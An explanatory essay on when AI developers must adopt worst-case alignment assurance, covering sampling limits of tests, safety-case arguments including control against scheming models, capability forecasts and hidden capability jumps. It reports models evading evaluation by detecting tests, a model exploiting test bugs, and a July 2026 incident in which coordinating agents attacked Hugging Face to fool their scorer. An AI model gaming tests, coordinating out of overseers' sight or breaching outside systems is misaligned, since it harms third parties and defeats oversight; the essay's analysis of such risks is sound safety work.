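# Adopting worst-case alignment assurance too late: how it could happen and whether it can be repaired

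## Typical-case and worst-case assurance, and what it means to be late

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act on the aims their developers intend. Alignment assurance means showing that a particular system does so reliably enough to justify training it further, using it or selling it. The evidence now comes mostly from tests in which developers run a model on many inputs, score the results and fix the faults they find. Many alignment researchers expect this to stop working at some level of capability, because a model that understands its situation could behave well while someone is checking and differently afterwards. They think that above that level, a developer needs an argument that holds even if the model is working against its overseers. A developer has switched too late if its models reach that level before the argument is ready.

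### One agent, two standards

Suppose a company wants to let a coding agent, a model that writes and changes software on its own, merge its work into the company's products without a human reading each change. The company worries about back doors, hidden flaws that would later give someone unauthorized access. It gives the agent 3,000 tasks from its past work, has experts read every result, and finds no back door.

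Typical-case assurance is confidence in a model that comes from its behaviour on sampled or expected inputs. If D is the distribution of tasks that the company draws from, the claim has the form

Pr(the agent fails on x, for x drawn from D) ≤ ε

for some small number ε. Worst-case assurance is an argument that the model stays safe on every relevant input, even if it is trying to defeat the checks:

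for every x in X, the agent does not fail on x.

Here X is the set of all situations the agent could encounter in use, including rare ones, those an outsider deliberately creates, and those the agent itself causes.

A short calculation shows how strongly the clean result supports the first claim. If the agent fails on a share p of tasks, the chance of N clean results in a row is (1 − p)^N. A 95% confidence limit rules out every p that would make the clean run less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is about 3/N for large N because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Zero failures in 3,000 trials therefore puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.1%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, uses the same calculation to put the upper limit on the false positive rate at 13.9% after zero false positives in 20 trials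 and 5.4% after zero in 54. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds that ruling out a 1% harm rate takes 299 clean prompts.

A cap of 0.1% can allow many failures at high volume. If the agent merges 10,000 changes a day, the test result would be consistent with ten back doors a day. To show that the expected number of failures over a deployment of M tasks is below one, the company would need about 3M clean tests, three times as many as the tasks in the deployment.

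Kaur also considers how much a clean benchmark run should change our belief about which of two models we have, when one does harm twice as often as the other. If the worse model does harm on one prompt in 1,000, a clean run over 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, multiplies the odds that we have the worse model by only 0.77. If it does harm on one prompt in 100, the same clean run multiplies the odds by about 0.07, which is strong evidence that we have the better model. Benchmarks are therefore informative about common harms but much less so about rare ones. Even with 100,000 prompts, which Kaur takes as a ceiling for a feasible benchmark, a clean run cannot halve the odds if the worse model's harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

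This reasoning assumes that the tests resemble actual use. Suppose the agent plants a back door only when it finds the company's logging switched off, which happens on one task in 100,000. A sample of 3,000 tasks has about a 3% chance of including such a task, while the deployed agent meets one about every ten days. If the cue is instead something the test never contains, such as live traffic from real customers, increasing N doesn't help. The 3/N bound still holds for the distribution the company sampled, but the agent fails on a different one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which argues for quantitative safety guarantees, likewise warns that a system could subvert an evaluation by detecting features that only the test environment has. Kaur adds that if a model settles on one policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, its response to every prompt depends on that single choice,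 which limits how much any number of prompts can reveal.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) refines the sampling argument by giving developers a rule for when to stop testing. The tester draws tasks one at a time, checks each output for a new kind of failure, and updates an upper bound on the chance that the next task will produce a new kind. The bound stays valid whenever the developer stops, which older estimators of the same quantity do not guarantee. This is a good method for a coding agent that makes honest mistakes. But its basic form assumes that test tasks come from the deployment distribution, its extension handles only shifts that the tester knows about, and both need a judge who can recognise a failure on inspection. A scheming model, which hides its own aims while appearing to cooperate, would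 try to break these assumptions.

Engineers in other industries use redundancy to get past the limits of sampling. Suppose the company adds two automated reviewers, each of which misses one back door in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same one only once in a million. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, rely on this kind of fault tolerance against what they call black swans, inputs too rare to turn up in evaluation but common enough to turn up in deployment. They also explain that this protection breaks down when failures share a cause. An agent that searches for a change both reviewers will pass is one such cause. They warn that correlated failures could be catastrophic without any earlier signs of trouble.

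### Reasons for assuming the worst

Most engineering relies on estimates of how often things go wrong, and nobody assumes that a lift is trying to fall. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), an essay by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes the usual reasons for treating AI models differently. Shlegeris wrote it after noticing that he had been conflating two of them.

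One reason is that an unaligned AI is optimising against you. If ten clever people search its proposals for hidden catches, it will probably find one that they miss. Even if only a tiny share of possible actions would be disastrous, the AI is selecting for that share.

Another reason to assume the worst case is generality. Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper on every message because a scheme that works against a permanent eavesdropper also works without one, even though they don't believe someone is always listening. Alignment researchers do the same when they set themselves a problem with no interpretability tools (methods for reading a model's internal workings), although they expect to have some.

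The third reason is that effort matters most where the outcome is most uncertain. If the chance of a good outcome follows a logistic curve in alignment progress minus the difficulty of the problem, a little more progress raises that chance about 25 times as much when it is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. A researcher who thinks disaster is unlikely should therefore work on worlds that are worse than expected, where the work is more likely to change the outcome, and one who thinks disaster is likely should work on worlds that are better than expected.

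The generality and effort reasons are about how to choose research problems, and they hold whatever the model can do. But the adversary reason depends on the model's capabilities. An agent that cannot tell a test from real use, or cannot plan a back door that a reviewer would miss, cannot exploit the gaps in a test, whatever its goals. A capability threshold, a level of ability at which stricter safety requirements apply, is therefore a sensible trigger for worst-case assurance.

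Shlegeris contrasts the adversary with training, a similar-looking case that he had been getting wrong. Training is not adversarial, so what matters is how common bad models are among those it could produce. If half are aligned, the developer has an even chance of getting an aligned one. That proportion may depend on capability, though. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* argues that more capable models, which can do more reasoning out of sight, are more likely to come out of training strategically deceptive. They are also given more work and more access, and are more likely to succeed if they turn on their developer. The essay's rough guess is that, without special countermeasures, AI systems able to triple the pace of AI research would carry a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The guess rises to 5% for a tenfold speed-up and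 25% for systems just able to automate the research completely. These are one author's very uncertain judgements, and I would put little weight on any single figure. The steepness matters for timing, because a hundredfold rise in risk over a few steps of capability would leave little time to catch up.

The most serious objection came from a machine-learning researcher, in the discussion under Shlegeris's essay, whose doctoral thesis dealt with worst-case assumptions. The researcher argued that most such assumptions make the problem impossible, while assumptions grounded in experiment may generalize far, even to AI of human-level generality. For example, the researcher thought the techniques of the time could not produce language models that resist every adversarial input. Another participant replied that whether a worst-case guarantee is possible depends on what it requires. No learning algorithm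 predicts well in every conceivable world, but some can be guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best fixed strategy in each one, and "does not deliberately harm its owner" might be a similarly modest requirement.

The reply has some force, because the company needs to prove only that its agent never plants a back door on purpose, which is much less to prove than that it writes flawless code on every input. But the exchange produced no method for proving even that. The dispute depends on whether evidence from models too weak to deceive anyone also holds for models that could. If it does, typical-case assurance may suffice and switching late does little harm. If it does not, and worst-case assurance is impossible, switching earlier would not help either, and the remaining choices are to keep models capable of deception under restraint or not to build them.

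### What a developer would have to argue

The usual way to provide either kind of assurance is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators and firms in nuclear power and aviation already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts of a safety case: objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and a scope within which they hold. Reviewers presume the system unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them.

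Clymer and colleagues use a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the deployment period to illustrate an acceptable limit. If the company in the example treats any back door as the catastrophe, then over a year at 10,000 changes a day, the failure rate can be at most about 3 in 10 billion per change. By the 3/N rule, the company would need some 11 billion clean trials to demonstrate that rate by sampling alone. It has to rely on other arguments, which Clymer and colleagues sort into four kinds.

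| Argument | Claim | In the example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting | The agent cannot write a back door that an expert would miss | The model staying weak, and tests that would reveal it if it were not |
| Control | The system could not cause it under the restrictions in force | The agent could write one, but the reviewers would catch it | Restrictions that the model cannot evade |
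| Trustworthiness | The system could cause it and would not | The agent could get one through and never tries | Knowing how the model will behave when it has a real opportunity |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the system safe | Another AI vouches for the agent | An adviser whose own trustworthiness someone has established |

They expect developers to rely on these arguments in that order as models improve. Inability arguments are the easiest to make and can be very strong, especially when there is a wide margin between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. They are also the first to stop working. Clymer and colleagues think a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably already have some of the dangerous abilities, such as earning enough to support itself and copying itself across the internet.

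Control stays useful for longer. It is a limited worst-case argument, because it assumes that the model is pursuing its best strategy for causing harm and tries to show that this strategy fails. Its weak point is the red team, the people who play the attacker. They know the countermeasures and can try again after each failure, but if the model plans better than they do, their failure to find a successful attack is only weak evidence that the model would fail too.

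A trustworthiness argument has to work for a model that could cause serious harm if it tried. Sampled good behaviour is the weakest evidence in this case, because a model waiting for an opportunity to cause harm would produce the same sample. Clymer and colleagues judge that making such arguments conservatively for advanced systems will probably take "fundamental research advances". Buhl and colleagues wrote in the same year that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. Deferring to an AI adviser does not avoid this problem, because the adviser needs its own trustworthiness argument.

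### The definition of late

A developer is late if the inability argument stops being true at time A and a trustworthiness argument becomes available only at a later time B. The lateness is B − A. If a control argument holds from A until time C, the developer is exposed only from C to B, and with good enough control it could be late for years without harm. But control also relies on limits to the model's ability, so the progress that ended the inability argument gradually weakens control too.

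Time A passes without any visible sign. The safety case on file stays the same after it stops being true, and the company goes on citing it. Four events therefore matter, normally in this order: the model crosses the threshold, someone notices, someone with authority decides that the old kind of evidence is no longer enough, and worst-case assurance is put in place. The lead time, between the last two events, is the time needed to develop, check and install a method. Lateness is the total time from the first event to the last.

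Each interval can shrink, and the first can turn negative. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case that allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and requires a new case once the model has used up that allowance. An alarm set well below the danger level can go off before the model reaches that level. Starting research early also shortens the last interval, though the developer still has to check the method on the actual model and build it in.

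Lateness should be measured from internal deployment, when a developer starts using a model in its own work, rather than from public release. Clymer and colleagues include internal deployment among the decisions that need a safety case, and give the automation of machine-learning research as an example. The company's coding agent could be merging changes into the code that trains its successor months before any customer sees the agent. If the inability argument has failed by then, the developer is already late.

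## How far ahead the switch must begin

To avoid being late, a developer has to start work on worst-case assurance while its models are still below the dangerous level. How far below depends on how fast the models improve. A short formula shows the relationship, but the numbers in the worked example are only illustrative, because nobody knows what level of ability is dangerous or how long the missing research will take.

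### A formula for the alarm

We can measure the ability of the example company's coding agent by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, counted in the time a skilled human would need. If the horizon doubles every T months, it will be 2^(t/T) times as long after t months.

The company picks an alarm level. The agent might pass that level the day after a test, and the next test would reveal this D1 months later. Managers then take D2 months to decide on the switch, and preparing the stricter method, which is mostly research, takes another R months. Over those D1 + D2 + R months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^((D1 + D2 + R)/T). For the method to be ready when the horizon reaches a dangerous length, H_danger, the agent's horizon when it passes the alarm level can be no longer than H_danger divided by that factor.

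Tests also tend to understate what a model can do, because testers prompt it badly or because it holds back. If they show a horizon g times too short, the company has to set the alarm lower again by the same factor:

H_alarm = H_danger / (g × 2^((D1 + D2 + R)/T))

Suppose an agent becomes dangerous when it can do a month's work, or 167 hours. Ability doubles every four months, tests take place every three months and understate ability fourfold, and the decision takes one month. If the research takes 24 months, the delays add up to 28 months, which is seven doublings or a factor of 128. Multiplying by 4 for the understatement gives 512, and 167 hours divided by 512 is about 20 minutes. The company therefore has to act when its tests show an agent that can do 20 minutes' work. If the research takes only six months, the delays add up to 10 months, or two and a half doublings, and the company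 can wait until the tests show about 7.4 hours.

### Measured horizons and doubling times

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of software and research tasks and ran AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, they fitted a curve of success rate against the time people took and found the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

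| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
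| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | none usable |

METR (2026) published the first five rows in January with a larger set of tasks. It corrected a calculation mistake that March, so its current values may differ a little. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and the last row comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

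The 20-minute alarm falls between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, could already do 40-minute tasks. The alarm would therefore have sounded by then at the latest. A company that took a month to decide and then began a 24-month programme would finish in January 2027. The 7.4-hour alarm falls between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A company that heard it in February 2026 and also took a month to decide would have finished a six-month programme in September.

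In the illustration, the danger begins when the tests show 167/4, or about 42 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd of the organisation 80,000 Hours that the strongest available models can now do 30- to 40-hour tasks. Naam thinks such estimates badly overstate what the models can do in practice. This objection affects the formula and comes up again below.

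The answer also depends on the doubling time, for which METR's January release gives three values.

| Period | Doubling time | Alarm if R = 24 months | Alarm if R = 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223 on the older tasks) | 2 hours | 14 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 28 minutes | 8.3 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days (no interval given) | 3 minutes | 3.9 hours |

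If the doubling time is 89 days and the programme takes 24 months, the alarm should have sounded when models were about as capable as GPT-4. The uncertainty within a single row is also large. Across the interval for the doubling time since 2023, the alarm for a 24-month programme falls at a time horizon between 10 minutes and just over an hour. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024.

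Newer evidence points to faster growth in at least one company. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports their conclusion that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

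The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts in response to the finding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Naam is less impressed, because some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals and because the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending on computing and other inputs explains much of it.

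The effect of a twofold speed-up on the formula depends on the starting doubling time. Halving seven months gives three and a half, close to the figure already used in the illustration. Halving four months gives two, which lowers the 24-month alarm to nine seconds. That is less than the roughly 30 seconds Lee gives for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

### The terms that matter most

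Each part of the formula is measured in doublings, so the parts are easy to compare. In the 24-month example, the research takes six doublings, the fourfold understatement adds two, the wait for the next test adds three quarters of a doubling, and the decision adds one quarter. Research accounts for two thirds of the nine-doubling total.

Halving the research time to 12 months would raise the alarm threshold from 20 minutes to 2.6 hours. Halving the understatement would raise it to 39 minutes, testing every month to 28 minutes, and deciding instantly to 23 minutes. Better tests and faster decisions help, but they can't make up for a method that takes two years to build. When research takes only six months, the understatement becomes the largest factor.

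The start date does not depend heavily on the danger level. Suppose the company's estimate is ten times too low, and its agent becomes dangerous only at ten work-months. The company then gains 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. Because the programme takes two years, the company would still have to start long before the agent looked dangerous.

A given percentage change in the doubling time has the largest effect on the alarm, because the doubling time divides every delay. With 28 months of delay, a doubling time 10% shorter than expected lowers the alarm by about 42%. The company cannot change the doubling time if its competitors set it. It can reduce R, the least certain number in the formula, by doing some of the research before the alarm.

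### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats growth as exponential at a fixed rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits an exponential because it matched the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. But the company has to forecast the rate over the 28 months after the alarm. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, 28 months would contain about 11 doublings instead of seven, and the alarm would have to be set at under one minute instead of 20. Sudden jumps would leave even less warning. If growth slowed instead, the company would have funded its research earlier than it had to, which is a much less serious mistake.

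Informed forecasters have recently expected slower progress than occurred. In January 2026 Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours. By early March she thought the forecast was much too conservative, and in May METR added Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

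The tests also become unreliable near the level that matters. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable on that set of tasks, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on five and estimated the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, exploited bugs in the tests so often that METR (2026) found the result depended heavily on how it treated the cheating. The Decoder reports a range of 11.3 to over 270 hours, which is more than four and a half doublings, or about 18 months of progress at the illustration's rate. A company that planned to start the switch when its tests showed 42 hours could not have trusted that result, but the tests still work at 20 minutes and 7 hours, where alarms could be set instead.

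In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next set of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models were weaker on work that called for judgment, and METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

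A deeper problem is that a time horizon does not measure danger. METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire, not for someone who knows the project. METR stressed in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that ability varies greatly from one type of task to another. Setting the danger level at one work-month of software tasks is a convenience. A model could be dangerous well below that level if causing harm depends more on persuasion or hacking than on long projects, or harmless well above it if the model has no access to anything important.

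Naam objects that AI agents can do much less in real work than their benchmark scores suggest. Agents inside Google succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of up to about nine minutes. For agents inside OpenAI, the figure is about 16 minutes after an adjustment for impossible tasks and broken tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If Naam is right and danger means a month of real work, the benchmark overstates ability, which pushes g the other way. Combining a 33-fold overstatement with the fourfold understatement moves the 24-month alarm from 20 minutes to about 11 hours on METR's scale, a level Opus 4.6 reached in February 2026. Naam himself observes that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. A 33-fold gap is five, which gives the company about 20 more months, but it still needs to start early.

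The stronger part of the objection is that real-world ability is also growing more slowly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Rough curves fitted to those figures put the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. Each month's curve rests on only two data points, and researchers may hand over harder tasks as agents improve, but the slower growth of the 80% horizon agrees with Naam's reading.

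The success rate that matters depends on the harm. An agent that would lose its access after one failed attempt needs high reliability to do harm, and if the 80% horizon keeps growing this slowly, the company has years. But a company that runs thousands of copies of the agent gives it thousands of attempts, and for some harms one success is enough. The safer guide is then the 50% horizon, or an even longer one at a lower success rate.

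How long a model can reason without writing its steps down may track deception more closely than the length of the software tasks it can complete, because longer unwritten reasoning leaves overseers less to read. *Think Fast* extrapolated data up to April 2026 and gave a median forecast that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reran the same tasks on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and roughly estimated its horizon at 15 to 40 minutes.

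## Capability jumps that tests miss

The formula for the alarm assumes that a company can test its model at intervals and watch its ability rise. But a model can improve steadily while going from almost never succeeding at a dangerous task to succeeding about half the time. The simplest case is a task with many steps, such as breaking into a computer network, where one failed step can end the attempt.

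### Steady gains on long tasks

Suppose an attack takes n steps in a row and the model succeeds at each step independently with probability p. It completes the whole attack with probability p^n. For 32 steps, raising p from 90% to 98% increases the completion rate from about 3% to about 52%. The average number of steps completed before the first failure, p(1 − p^n)/(1 − p), rises more gradually as p increases.

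| Success per step | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full completion | Chance of at least one completion in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% | 30% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 88% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% | over 99% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 73% | over 99% |

A tester who makes ten attempts and records only whether each one succeeds will probably see no successes at 90% and almost certainly none at 80%. If the tester counts steps instead, the average doubles from 80% to 90%.

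The jump takes months, though. If the failure rate per step, ε, is small, the chance of completing n steps, p^n, is close to e^(−nε), and the model has an even chance of completing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. Halving the failure rate doubles the length of task the model can manage, so if the failure rate halves every four months, we would expect the time horizon to double every four months. At that pace, cutting the failure rate from 10% to 2% takes 2.3 halvings, or about nine months. A company that made hundreds of attempts every three months would record completion rates of about 3%, 14%, 32% and 51%.

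Nine months is still far too short if the company needs two years to develop worst-case assurance. Counting steps gives it more notice, because the failure rate takes about 13 months to fall from 20% to 2%, but that isn't enough either. The company would have to test much shorter chains and know which steps the dangerous task requires.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

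AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

These results roughly fit the formula. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to 95.3% success per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 corresponds to 97.6%, so the failure rate per step about halved. The formula predicts completion rates of 22% and 46%, but AISI saw 0% and 30%. Ten attempts are too few to rule out chance, but a likelier reason for the shortfall is that real steps are not equally hard. If most attempts stall at the same two or three steps, the completion rate jumps when a model gets past them, and the average number of steps does little to predict the jump.

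Small samples also make the improvement between the two checkpoints hard to judge. Two models that each had a 45% chance of finishing would differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer checkpoint finished AISI's other simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts, so some of the gain is probably real.

The simulations are easier than most real targets because they have no active defenders and don't penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, but AISI doesn't know how the model would do against well-defended ones.

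### Tests that run out of hard tasks

A test can also miss a jump because its tasks are too easy for the model. METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if the model fails some tasks. If it passes nearly all of them, METR cannot tell a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200. This is why METR distrusts its estimates above 16 hours, a length that only five of its tasks reach. METR had already acknowledged in January 2026 that the newest models failed relatively few of its tasks, and it was working on harder ones.

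AISI ran into the same limit. Its set of short, self-contained hacking tasks includes only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted its cap on how much text the model could process. AISI keeps that cap low because without it the models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a time horizon. Both models beat AISI's earlier trend by a wide margin, but AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off break or the start of a faster trend.

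Tests of unwritten reasoning are also close to their ceiling. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, a range of almost three doublings, because the model nearly saturated the tasks.

Developers can write harder tests, as METR did in November, but they need time to write them and to find out how long people take to complete them. If a model improves during that time, its capabilities will seem to have jumped when developers first use the new tests.

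The time-horizon scale can exaggerate a jump, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 20-minute alarm in the earlier illustration falls in the range where difficulty barely changes. A model with a 3-minute horizon may be only a small improvement away from setting it off, so a company that needs a 20-minute alarm would be safer acting when its models reach 2 or 3 minutes.

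### Agents that work together

Most tests measure one agent at a time, so they miss what several copies could gain by working together. Suppose again that an agent succeeds at each of 32 steps 90% of the time, but that when it fails, another copy can take over at the same step. With two copies, the chance of getting past each step is 99%, and the group completes the attack 73% of the time. With three, it completes the attack 97% of the time, compared with 3% for a single agent. These figures assume that the copies fail independently and that a failed attempt does not alert a defender. Copies of one model often fail in the same way, so the real gain would be smaller.

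In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents worked together, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. Some of the tasks appear to have been impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

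Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a channel where they could leave messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

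Between July 11 and 13, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on July 19 and connected it to the break-in the next day.

Earlier tests had not shown that agents would do this. In Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators recalls that six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating involved a single agent that changed its test or opened a file of answers. She had expected to find that a few agents had broken out separately. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorization. It built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym only after the incident. On that test, the safeguards and instructions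 used in ChatGPT can cut the rate of compromise more than a hundredfold, which suggests that the setting mattered as well as the model.

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores because the results would help the others. But nobody ran lone agents for the same length of time as a comparison. The investigators also had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. They warn that Sol may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Some of the group's efforts broke down in conflict.

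About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that planned closer scrutiny only after a much larger training run would have had no reason to apply it to this model.

OpenAI had other warnings. Agents in training had begun leaving one another notes in May, and a security monitor flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI found only after the attack, when it reviewed its training records, that agents had gradually begun to probe systems outside their tasks more often during one training run.

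### Gains between tests and before release

A test result describes one version of a model on one date. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint improved without a new release, and AISI concludes more generally that its estimates of what AI can do can change even when the model is the same. Outside testers also leave gaps. METR warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. In August it still listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as models without a time horizon. Each measurement takes METR at least one or two weeks.

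The most capable models may not be public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released when METR published its assessment in November. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At that rate, models improve as much in the three months between tests as they previously did in nearly six. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had earlier reported a factor of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models.

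In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), the blogger thezvi writes that public models alone are consistent with steady progress and a single step up at Mythos Preview. When internal models are added, the data fit a general acceleration instead. A company can handle a single step by raising its safety margin once, but under an acceleration it has to keep raising the margin. Outsiders who see only public models cannot tell which applies.

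### The case for smooth progress

The broadest public measure shows little sign of a jump. Epoch AI, which maintains the original index, scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year and close to its trend of 14 or 15. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration also depends on the method used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable analysis choices and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. One explanation METR offers is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the acceleration never happened.

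The trend in time horizons is also robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could still be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the date of an alarm by about five months at a four-month doubling time. The doubling time could also change if METR's more skilled testers took the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

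The best-known argument that jumps are illusory comes from *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). Other researchers had reported abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as language models grew. The paper traced many of these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring and found that progress looked smooth when the scores gave partial credit. The arithmetic is the same as for the 32-step attack, because all-or-nothing scoring counts an answer as right only if every word is right.

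The argument is sound, but it is only partly reassuring about safety. A tester can give partial credit, but an intruder who completes 22 of 32 steps has still not taken over the network. Smooth scores can give early warning if the tester has picked the right steps to score.

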